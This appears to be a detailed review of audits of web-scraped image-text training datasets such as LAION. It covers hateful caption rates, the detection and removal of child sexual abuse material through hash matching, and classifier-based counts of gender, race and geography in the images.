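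The denominator should equal the overall rate of hateful captions, but it is 0.414 percent instead of 0.344. The numbers would agree if only 1.7 percent of the sampled images had the explicit tag, in which case 69 percent of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. For targeted captions, the same two calculations leave 27 and 39 percent, so an image filter works better against text that singles out a group. An appendix to the paper also gives 0.501 as the lowest hateful score among pairs tagged explicit, but the main table puts 91 percent of them at 0.25 or below.

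A later study, *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025), found something similar in the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. A classifier called Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions, and two other models together flagged 7,111 images as unsafe. The two lists contain 7,531 different pairs, so 420 of the flagged captions, or 47 percent, must belong to images that were not flagged. This study's image check covered more than sexual content, which may be why it caught somewhat more.

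Birhane and colleagues found that some of the surviving captions describe sexual violence against women, even though the pictures they accompany are inoffensive. They recommend filtering both text and images, and publishing the raw scores of several detectors so that users can set their own thresholds. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories would want a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photographs.

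### What other classifiers find

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) analyses ten large text collections, including the captions of LAION-2B-en. A classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter flagged 1.09 percent of the captions as toxic, and a list of offensive words matched 0.89 percent. Both rates are about three times the rate from pysentimiento.

That classifier flagged a smaller share of texts in LAION-2B-en than in any of the other nine collections, but only because its captions are so short. Their median length is 10 tokens (words or parts of words), while a typical document in C4, a large collection of web pages, has 227. Per token, however, LAION-2B-en had the most matches with possibly offensive terms for minorities, nearly five times as many as the next-highest collection.

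The threshold can matter even more than the classifier. Gadre and colleagues ran Detoxify, a toolkit for detecting toxic comments, on one million captions from Common Crawl. At a threshold of 0.1, it flagged 1.4 percent as insults and 0.3 percent as attacks on someone's identity. At 0.01, the figures were 35 and 1.8 percent. After reviewing examples, they chose 0.1 for CommonPool and discarded any caption that exceeded it on at least one of seven scores. The classifier had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English.

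Replacing captions is another way to reduce hateful text. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) presents a dataset in which a model wrote new, detailed captions for web images. With a threshold of 0.2, Detoxify flagged 0.75 percent of the original captions and 0.13 percent of the new ones. The images stay the same, so this does not remove explicit pictures.

None of these measurements includes LAION-400M, so they can't confirm that the rate of hateful captions rose between the two datasets. They do show that pysentimiento's rate is at the low end of what classifiers report.

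### Is size the cause?

Making a dataset larger doesn't by itself change its percentage of hateful captions. Gadre and colleagues drew the smaller versions of CommonPool at random from the larger ones, so all of them should have the same share of hateful captions, apart from chance. If LAION-2B-en has a higher share than LAION-400M, the pairs that LAION added must differ from the earlier ones. Schuhmann and colleagues describe LAION-400M as a subset of LAION-5B. If all of LAION-400M's pairs are also in LAION-2B-en, the rate of hateful captions among the remaining 1.9 billion pairs is about 0.354 percent.

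One known difference is the CLIP threshold, which LAION lowered from 0.3 to 0.28. Both versions of the paper mention this as a possible cause. They also suggest that LAION's software may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, but they don't test either explanation.

Some weak, indirect evidence supports the threshold explanation. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 33 million of the roughly 130 million CommonPool pairs from NSFW websites pass DataComp's CLIP filter, or about 25 percent, compared with 30 percent of all pairs. Pairs from such sites therefore seem to get slightly lower CLIP scores than others, and a lower threshold may let in slightly more than their share. The effect wouldn't have to be large, because if a third of LAION-2B-en scored between 0.28 and 0.3, a rate of 0.44 percent in that third would explain the entire increase. But CommonPool captions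 are a different population, and nobody can infer from them what happens in such a narrow band of scores.

An easy, direct test would be to drop all pairs with a CLIP score below 0.3 from the LAION-2B-en sample and compute the rate again. LAION's table lists the score of every pair. Birhane and colleagues shared their data for the 16 million sampled captions, so an auditor would not have to rerun the classifier.

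Pornography could also explain the rise. If captions of explicit images had a hate rate of 6.25 percent in both datasets and other captions a rate of 0.24 percent, the share of explicit images would only have to grow by about 0.8 percentage points to produce the whole difference. Birhane and colleagues could not run their image analysis on LAION-400M, because it has the three older tags instead of continuous scores. Since pornographic captions are counted as hate, it is unclear whether the larger dataset has more racism, more pornography or both. Counting them is defensible, because many of them degrade women and pysentimiento's developers trained it to detect misogyny.

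Repeated captions are a third possible explanation. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that 54 percent of the captions in LAION-2B-en are duplicates and that the most common caption, "Front Cover", appears 1,003,863 times. The excess is about 1.1 million flagged captions, so a few frequently repeated slogans or product descriptions could account for much of it. Counting each distinct caption once would show whether they do.

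The June version's title refers to "hate scaling laws". In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula for how a quantity changes with size. Researchers normally fit it to measurements at many sizes, and two datasets are too few because many different curves pass through any two points. The November version dropped the phrase from its title. It also left out the June version's tests of models trained on the two datasets, in which the model trained on the larger one more often classified Black people as criminals. The hate rates stayed the same, as did the conclusion that scale "exacerbates hateful content". Both versions include a request for other researchers to repeat the comparison with different classifiers.

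The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that builders who want five times as many pairs may have to accept worse ones because the web has a limited supply of well-captioned images. In the June version, Birhane and colleagues suspected that LAION had loosened its threshold to get past five billion pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues say instead that they chose the thresholds by inspecting test results, and LAION had already found 0.28 acceptable in many cases when it built LAION-400M. If the suspicion is right, the desire for a larger dataset did lead to more hateful captions, because LAION loosened its filter to get one. LAION could then have avoided those captions by keeping the stricter threshold, but the dataset would have been smaller.

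## Finding and removing child sexual abuse material

An auditor can check a pornography classifier by viewing some of the images it flags, but doing the same for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would be illegal in most countries. Most American institutions are not allowed to view such images even to confirm what they are, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). LAION's table of links is public, but a researcher who downloaded the pictures to count the illegal ones would then possess those illegal images.

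A few organisations have permission to view child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has an agreement with prosecutors that lets it download and view abuse images. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, so researchers elsewhere send suspected cases to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for confirmation. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and do this work in a secured police facility.

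Auditors without permission to view abuse images search for them using hashes, which are short codes computed from images. Child-protection organisations compute a hash for each abuse image they know of and share lists of these hashes. An auditor computes the same kind of hash for the images in a dataset and looks for matches, so only someone with permission ever has to look at the images.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

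A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file. MD5, the type in most of the lists that LAION later used, turns a file of any size into 128 bits. Comparing the 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B with a list of 16 million hashes takes about 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons, but there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible hashes, so the chance of even one accidental match is less than one in a billion trillion. However, shrinking a picture or saving it again at lower quality produces a file with an entirely different hash, which no longer matches the one on the list.

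A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like, so an altered copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, works this way. In general, such software treats images x and y as the same picture if the distance d between their hashes h is no greater than a chosen limit t:

$$d(h(x),h(y))\le t$$

A higher limit catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look similar.

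Both kinds of hash can match only images that someone has already discovered and added to a list. To find unlisted images, an auditor needs a classifier that estimates from the picture whether it shows abuse, and classifiers make far more mistakes than hash matching.

A perceptual hash has to be computed from the image, so an auditor who starts from LAION's links can check only those that still work. LAION computed exact hashes in early 2023 so that users could detect swapped pictures, and an auditor can use these to check images that have since gone offline.

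### The Stanford investigation

LAION's developers knew by 2021 that their data might contain CSAM. That year, lead engineer Richard Vencu wrote in the group's public chat that they had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

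David Thiel carried out the first systematic search, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started in September 2023 after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample of links, which came with the tip, produced no matches.

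The team then sent web addresses from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and fingerprinted the pictures, so nobody at Stanford downloaded or saw them. The service accepted five addresses a second by default. Checking all of LAION-5B at that speed would have taken 37 years, so the team began with entries that LAION's own classifier had marked as explicit. The team sent matches to the Canadian Centre, whose staff could view the pictures and discard false matches. The confirmed cases then helped the team choose several hundred thousand more candidates.

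Two other checks covered some of what PhotoDNA could miss. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, screened for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian Centre reviewed its top results. The team also compared the exact hashes in LAION's data with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States.

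The investigation found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. It had examined over 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half a percent of the dataset, but the number of suspected instances can't be scaled up to the whole because the team deliberately picked the most suspicious entries.

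Thiel calls the result a significant undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, LAION's classifier misses some explicit images, and the team had no access to LAION's original downloads. About 30 percent of the addresses the team checked were already dead. If abuse images were as common behind dead links as behind live ones, the true number would be about 1.4 times the number found (1/0.7). Thiel expects abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures and guesses that the total was two to five times the count.

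The 1,008 confirmed cases are a firm minimum, but some of the other 2,218 suspected cases may be false matches or show people whose age nobody can determine.

Many of these images were on mainstream platforms that scan for known CSAM. Thiel attributes this to platforms usually scanning a picture only when someone uploads it. A picture uploaded before the scanning began, or before its hash was on a list, stays up unless the platform checks its older files.

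### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Computer security researchers normally give a developer time to fix a flaw before telling the public. But Stanford had reported the image addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Unlike LAION, those organisations can get the pictures themselves taken offline.

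Deleting the links was complicated too. The platforms that host such datasets record every change, so if only the illegal entries had been removed, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions. Thiel thought at the time that the datasets would have to be substantially rebuilt. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries so that the illegal ones would be hard to pick out.

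LAION then compared its stored hashes with lists from three sources between February and April 2024.

| Source of the list | Hashes | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The results depend heavily on which hash list is used. A curator who had used only the IWF's 2.2 million hashes would have found 18 entries and might have concluded that the dataset was nearly clean.

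About 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, although they presumably came from pictures that the Stanford team had reached through LAION's links. Some websites may have served a slightly different file in late 2023 than when LAION computed its hashes, which would prevent an exact match.

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. LAION is right that many of these links are dead. But exact matching misses resized copies of known images and all unknown images, so 2,236 is not an upper bound on the abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION also infers that about 1,228 of the links were dead, because Stanford had found only 1,008 live ones. That inference would hold only if Stanford had checked all the links, but it had examined only a small part of the dataset.

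On 30 August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B in two versions. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries, including the 2,236 matches and some ordinary photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported. The "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million, including most of the pornography. People who have the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed, without learning which of them were illegal.

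LAION can't make them do so. Thousands of people may hold copies of the old table, and those who downloaded the pictures may still have abuse images that have since vanished from the web. Thiel told Hendrix that the legal position of these people is unclear, because possession laws were written with intentional collectors in mind. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford report advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or work with intermediaries to clean it.

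### Could LAION have prevented it?

Thiel believes that LAION could have kept out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION's software had to download each picture to compute its CLIP score, so it could have checked each one against a hash list at the same time. Instead, LAION relied on CLIP and keywords. Thiel considered some of the keywords poorly chosen because they described legal concepts that an image model was unlikely to have learned. Fortune quoted a similar criticism, that AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset.

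LAION replied that it had developed filters against illegal content before the first release and had described them publicly in August 2021. In December 2023 it said it was working with the IWF to identify illegal material. After the clean-up, it concluded that even the best filters cannot guarantee protection and that dataset builders should get hash lists from expert organisations. LAION thus largely conceded Thiel's point, although it presented the conclusion as a lesson for the whole field.

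In 2024, the Canadian and British lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries, so at least 1,089 were found only through Thiel's hashes. These counts suggest that exact matching with the two lists would have removed about half. Perceptual matching during the download would probably have removed more, because it also recognises altered copies. The lists available in 2021 and 2022 were presumably shorter, though, and the organisations would have had to share them with a small, new nonprofit. Earlier advice would probably have prevented much of the problem, but hash lists could not have kept out abuse images that nobody had yet reported.

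### Later discoveries in other training sets

Stanford's investigation covered only LAION's data, so it did not show whether other datasets also contained CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports results for NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to recognise nudity. The Centre combined image matching with manual review and found nearly 680 images that were known or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

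That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one matched entry in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian staff could look at the pictures and counted a wider range of material, but a collection gathered for its nudity is likely to have a higher rate. The Centre did not search for unknown abuse images, so this count is also incomplete.

The NudeNet dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. Some researchers working on tools to keep harmful pictures off the internet had therefore probably stored abuse images on their own computers.

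Companies have also found child sexual abuse material in their own training data. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) described hundreds of thousands of reports that Amazon made to NCMEC in 2025. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Stanford CIS explained that Amazon had scanned its training data for known images of real victims. NCMEC counted Amazon's reports as AI-related, which made them easy to mistake for reports of AI-generated images.

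Nearly all the matches were wrong. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) gave a 2025 total of 1,098,047 possible instances. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. The scan's precision was thus 0.4 percent, whereas false matches were rare when Thiel used PhotoDNA.

Amazon did not explain the errors in its letter or give the number of files scanned, but a large scan can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, wrongly flagging one picture in 5,000 would produce about 1.2 million of them. Hash matches in a large dataset need to be confirmed before their count can give a reliable estimate of how many abuse images it contains. The 4,376 confirmed cases are still about four times as many as Stanford confirmed in LAION-5B, and Amazon says that before training it removed everything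 it had flagged.

NCMEC also needs to know where an image came from to have it taken down. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reported that Amazon at first said it could not provide this information. By April, Amazon had supplied the web addresses it could find for the confirmed images.

Outsiders can't check claims about closed datasets the way Thiel checked LAION-5B. A lawsuit described in Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on CSAM.

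Classifiers may eventually find more of the abuse images missing from hash lists. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier that detects CSAM in images. Human reviewers would still have to identify its false positives.

### Do these images affect what models can produce?

Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. Thiel was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in 2022, and estimated that people had built thousands of other models on it. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, told The Register that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5. Stability AI did not say whether the filtered part contained CSAM.

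When Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel praised LAION's work but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before, Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, which it called a planned retirement of old models. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it.

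It is uncertain how much the abuse images affected what the model can generate. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. The Stanford report says the CSAM may not have drastically increased this ability but probably had some influence. In a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn lists both the abuse images and the mixture of pornography with pictures of children as reasons the model is unusually dangerous.

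The most direct test of the abuse images' effect would be to train the same model with and without them and compare the results, but that would require someone to possess the images and produce more. A few thousand pictures among billions probably add little to a model's general ability. They could matter more for particular victims, because Stanford found some images several times in the dataset, and a model trained repeatedly on a picture is more likely to produce something resembling the person in it.

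*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested a much more drastic measure, removing all pictures of children from the training data. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a picture of a child wearing glasses, and measured how many attempts a user needed to generate one. Existing detectors could not find every child in the data, and with only a small percentage left, users needed just a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model. Even a perfect filter would fail if users could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on pictures they chose.

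The researchers concluded that such filtering gives limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models that anyone can download. The filtering also made the models worse at showing children in ordinary pictures. If removing nearly all children has so little effect, removing 2,236 links probably does even less to stop people from generating abuse images. The main reasons to remove the links are the law and the victims, whose pictures would otherwise keep circulating and influencing new images.

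The number of AI-generated abuse images has kept rising since the clean-up. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures can't show which training data made the images possible, and they depend partly on how hard the IWF looked.

### Who may test a model

The laws against CSAM also make it hard for developers to test whether their models can produce it, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The British Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they try to run such tests. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson proposed letting ministers create a legal defence for government-authorised testers. The defence would also cover tests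 for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

The bill that Hanson was amending became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence is not yet in force, according to the official text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a general-purpose model, so the offence seems aimed at versions that people have adapted for abuse.

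Hanson's letter is about testing what models can produce. It does not propose letting researchers open suspected abuse images in a training set, so dataset auditors would still need hash lists and help from organisations that are allowed to view the images.

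## Counting who appears in the images

LAION-400M has more than 100 million images of people, so auditors rely on software for most of the counting. One program finds the people, and another sorts them by perceived gender, race or age. The labels describe how someone looks to an observer or a classifier, which may differ from how that person identifies. Men outnumbered women and White people were by far the largest racial group in two counts, one of all the people software could find in LAION-400M and one of faces in a small sample of Re-LAION-5B. The measured size of these imbalances depends on the classifier and on the total used to calculate the percentages.

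### Finding and labelling people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues ran YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises, on the 375.7 million images they had downloaded in 2022. They searched only for people and kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.25. This low threshold catches more people but also produces more false detections. They obtained 276.8 million boxes, although the figure in an appendix is 267.4 million. One person checked 200 images and found that 82.5 percent were correct, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent had at least one person without a box.

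They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. All the images had been shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and a test on reduced photographs found that software's gender labels no longer reliably matched people's below 30 pixels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images, about 29 percent of the collection.

If the detector missed people from some groups more often than others, it would skew all later results. In one collection with human labels, YOLO11's recall was between 82 and 83 percent for every group, with slightly higher recall for men and White people. In another, recall was higher for women and people with darker skin. The detector therefore probably added little bias.

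Girrbach and colleagues used three vision-language models to label the gender in three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from every model, and used most of these to train a smaller, faster classifier. For race, they searched the captions for country names and related words, took a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept only those where all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. The trained gender and race classifiers then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

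About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. The rest showed mixed groups or gave no clear sign of gender. Men made up about 55 percent of the boxes with a single gender. The classifier labelled about 28 percent of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half "unclear" because it found no visible cue to race.

On held-out test images, the classifiers were right 97 percent of the time for gender and 87 percent for race. These figures overstate their accuracy because the test images were selected in the same way as the training images. The three models had agreed on gender for only 73 percent of the three million boxes, so the test leaves out most of the hard cases. The selection was much stricter for race, where the models agreed with each other and with the caption for 33.5 percent of the candidates for "Black"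 and 2.7 percent of those for "Latino". The classifier found 91 percent of the Latino people in the test, but the test included only those whom all three models had recognised as Latino. It may miss many others and so undercount the group.

### Counting faces in Re-LAION-5B

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 links from Re-LAION-5B, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part, and retrieved 464,161 images. A face detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. Two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, then estimated each person's gender, race and age.

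FairFace classified as male 57 percent of the faces in the English part and 61 percent of those in the multilingual part. DeepFace put the male share above 70 percent in both. Both classifiers labelled 50 to 60 percent of the faces White and classified most people as aged 20 to 39. Their results differed for smaller groups, with FairFace labelling more people Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did.

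Women were overrepresented among younger people and men among older people. The shift occurred at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace, which generally estimates higher ages. Both classifiers also found fewer Middle Eastern women than the overall shares of women and Middle Eastern people would predict. DeepFace found fewer Black women than predicted, while FairFace found slightly more than predicted.

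A White share of 50 to 60 percent seems to contradict the 28 percent in LAION-400M, but the two figures have different denominators. Girrbach and colleagues divided by all boxes, including people seen from behind or too blurred to classify. FairFace and DeepFace have no "unclear" label and assign a race to every face. If exactly half the boxes in LAION-400M were unclear, the White share of the remainder would be

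$$\frac{28}{100-50}=56\%$$

More than half were unclear, so the White share is above 56 percent, which is consistent with the count of faces. Two teams got similar results with different software and different ways of choosing images. A fault in one classifier therefore probably does not explain the White share, although all the classifiers could share a bias.

This comparison treats people labeled "unclear" as having the same racial mix as everyone else. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did people in other groups, and they suspect that the true White share is even higher. However, the classifier's scores for "Black" and "unclear" also tended to rise together, which could mean that it undercounts Black people too.

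### The margin of error

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report a margin of error of 0.51 percentage points. The formula is

$$\text{margin}=z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{37{,}331}}\approx 0.0051$$

Here n is the number of faces in the smaller of their two samples, p is the share being estimated, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. They set p to 0.5 because this gives the largest margin. The formula measures only how far a random sample is likely to differ from the full dataset by chance. It assumes that every label is correct and that the faces are a random selection from the dataset.

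At least one of the two classifiers, FairFace or DeepFace, must make more mistakes about gender on LAION's images than on its developers' benchmark. On those benchmarks, FairFace is right about gender 94 percent of the time and DeepFace 97.4 percent. If they did as well on LAION's images, they could disagree about at most 8.6 percent of the faces (6 plus 2.6), so their male shares could differ by at most 8.6 points. They actually differ by more than 9 points in the multilingual part and more than 13 in the English part. DeepFace is more likely to be doing worse than on its benchmark, because the male share in LAION-400M is closer to FairFace's estimate.

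Errors also matter for race. On its benchmark, FairFace correctly labels 93.7 percent of White faces and 75.4 percent of the others. If the true White share is p, and e is the share of non-White faces that FairFace mistakes for White, then

$$\text{reported share}=0.937\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

The value of e could be anywhere from 0, if FairFace only confuses non-White groups with one another, to 0.246, if it labels every misclassified non-White face White. A reported White share of 55 percent could then correspond to a true share between 44 and 59 percent, a range about 15 times as wide as a margin of 0.51 points implies. White people would still be the largest group by far, but they might not be a majority.

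### Link rot

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that only 46 percent of the links they sampled returned the original image. Losses had been much smaller a few years earlier: Girrbach and colleagues recovered 91 percent of LAION-400M in 2022, and *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 percent of the LAION-5B links it used were dead. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 46 percent includes only files that matched LAION's stored hash, which excludes recompressed copies.

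Link rot distorts a count only if some people's pictures disappear faster than others'. This could easily happen. Online shops delete photographs of clothes they no longer sell, while newspapers may keep pictures of politicians for decades. Suppose that 48 percent of the pictures of men had survived and 44 percent of those of women, and that 59 percent of the surviving faces were male. The original ratio of men to women would then be

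$$\frac{59}{41}\times\frac{44}{48}\approx 1.32$$

This corresponds to a male share of 57 percent. So a four-point difference in survival would shift the result by two points, about four times the reported margin.

Nobody can tell from the surviving images alone which groups have lost more pictures. Girrbach and colleagues have labels for people in images from 2022, so they could find out by checking which of those images' links still work. Which count is more useful depends on its purpose, since a developer who downloads the dataset now gets only the surviving images, but the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the larger 2022 collection.

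### How well people agree

To check their classifiers, Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 boxes, chosen so that every predicted gender and race was represented. They compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of boxes on which two labellers agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between a person and the classifier. If all eight labels, including "unclear", were equally common, chance agreement would be one in eight. A kappa of 0.654 would then mean the two people chose the same label for about 70 percent of the boxes.

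The classifier therefore agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, which is about the most anyone can expect. This doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate, because people disagree so often. White, Latino and Middle Eastern people were often confused with one another, as were East Asian and Southeast Asian people. Such mistakes matter most for small groups. If a group made up 1 percent of all boxes, mislabelling 3 percent of the White boxes as that group would nearly double its apparent size.

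Gender labels were much more reliable. Neither annotator labelled someone male when the classifier had labelled them female, or the reverse. The disagreements were about when to choose "mixed" or "unclear", for example when clothing was the only clue.

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used paid workers for the whole count. The workers labelled 35,347 people in images from Google's Conceptual Captions, with three workers for each person. They saw only the part of the image containing the person, so the surroundings could not influence their judgement of gender or race. They labelled 63.6 percent of the people as men, 35.1 percent as women and 62.5 percent as White. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa for three or more labellers, was 0.89 for gender and 0.41 for ethnicity. For skin tone, it was 0.24 on a six-step scale and 0.59 when the steps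 were reduced to "lighter" and "darker".

Nearly three quarters of the workers were American, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that similar backgrounds raised their agreement on ethnicity. However, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), which reports similar labels for 28,315 people in the MSCOCO photographs, found no systematic difference between annotators from different demographic groups.

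| Count | Dataset | Men among people with a gender label | White people among those with a race label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | LAION-400M | 55% | over 56% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, FairFace | Re-LAION-5B | 57–61% | 50–60% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, DeepFace | Re-LAION-5B | over 70% | 50–60% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Conceptual Captions | 64% | at least 62.5% |

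How unlabelled people are counted can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is less balanced than MSCOCO because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7. But 29 percent of the people in MSCOCO have no gender label, which makes its gap smaller. Among people with a gender label, men make up 67 percent in MSCOCO and 64 percent in Conceptual Captions. The same happens with skin tone, where the lighter group makes up 88 percent of labelled people in MSCOCO and 84 percent in Conceptual Captions.

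### CC12M and MONET

Girrbach and colleagues also applied their detector and classifiers to CC12M, a Google collection of 12 million image-text pairs. They found a similar mix of people, with a somewhat higher White share and more images that showed men and women together. CC12M did not come from LAION's software, so the imbalance is not peculiar to LAION. But the classifiers would probably repeat on CC12M any mistakes they made on LAION-400M, so the similar results do not confirm that the labels are right.

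Aubin and colleagues had a vision-language model label about five million images from MONET. It identified roughly equal numbers of images with mostly male and mostly female subjects, far more adults than children or elderly people, and mainly European and North American settings. Skin tones in MONET clustered in the middle of a six-step scale, whereas nearly half the people in Conceptual Captions were at the second-lightest step.

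These results do not necessarily mean that MONET is more balanced than LAION. The model gave each image one label for its predominant gender, so a picture of five men counted as much as a portrait of one woman. It also recorded the average skin tone, so a picture of one very light and one very dark person would count as medium. Aubin and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgement. Part of the difference may still be real, because MONET was filtered more strictly and contains generated images. MONET also includes the image files themselves, so link rot will not affect later counts.

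### Which countries the images show

Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for country names and their adjectives, such as "France" and "French". China had the most images, with 1.78 million, followed by France, the United States and India. Among images that also showed a person, the United States led with 603,457, barely ahead of India. African and South American countries had few images relative to their populations.

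This method misses captions that name only a city or a state, such as "a house in Texas", and probably undercounts countries whose people seldom add the country's name. It also counts "French doors" toward France and may count porcelain toward China. Only 24 percent of the images with "China" in the caption contained a person, compared with 36 percent for the United States.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to handle such cases. They collected English captions from Re-LAION, DataComp-1B and CC12M that contained one of 20 common words, such as "house", "road" or "flag". The model picked out place names, looked them up in a geographical database and chose the most likely country. On 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 percent of the countries the model named were correct, and it found 93 percent of the countries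 they had labelled. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the object named in the caption.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 percent of the images whose captions revealed a location. Africa had 3.8 percent, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there, and South America had 1.8 percent. In Re-LAION, the number of images from a country had a correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy, but only 0.26 with its population.

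More than half of the captions revealed no location. In Re-LAION, 17 percent of hotel captions lacked one, compared with 85 percent of living room captions, so the images that could be located are not a random sample. Someone advertising a hotel has more reason to mention a country than someone selling a sofa. If many of the living room images without a location come from American shops, the true American share is even higher, but this can't be determined from the captions.

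The language of the captions also makes a large difference. South America's share rose from 1.8 percent in English captions to 26.4 percent in Spanish ones, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions. However, according to *Babel-ImageNet* (2023), most LAION-5B captions with an identified language are in English or one of a few other languages. Schuhmann and colleagues report that ten languages, mostly European and East Asian, make up 56 percent of the multilingual part. This may be why Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found only slightly more racial diversity there than in the English part.

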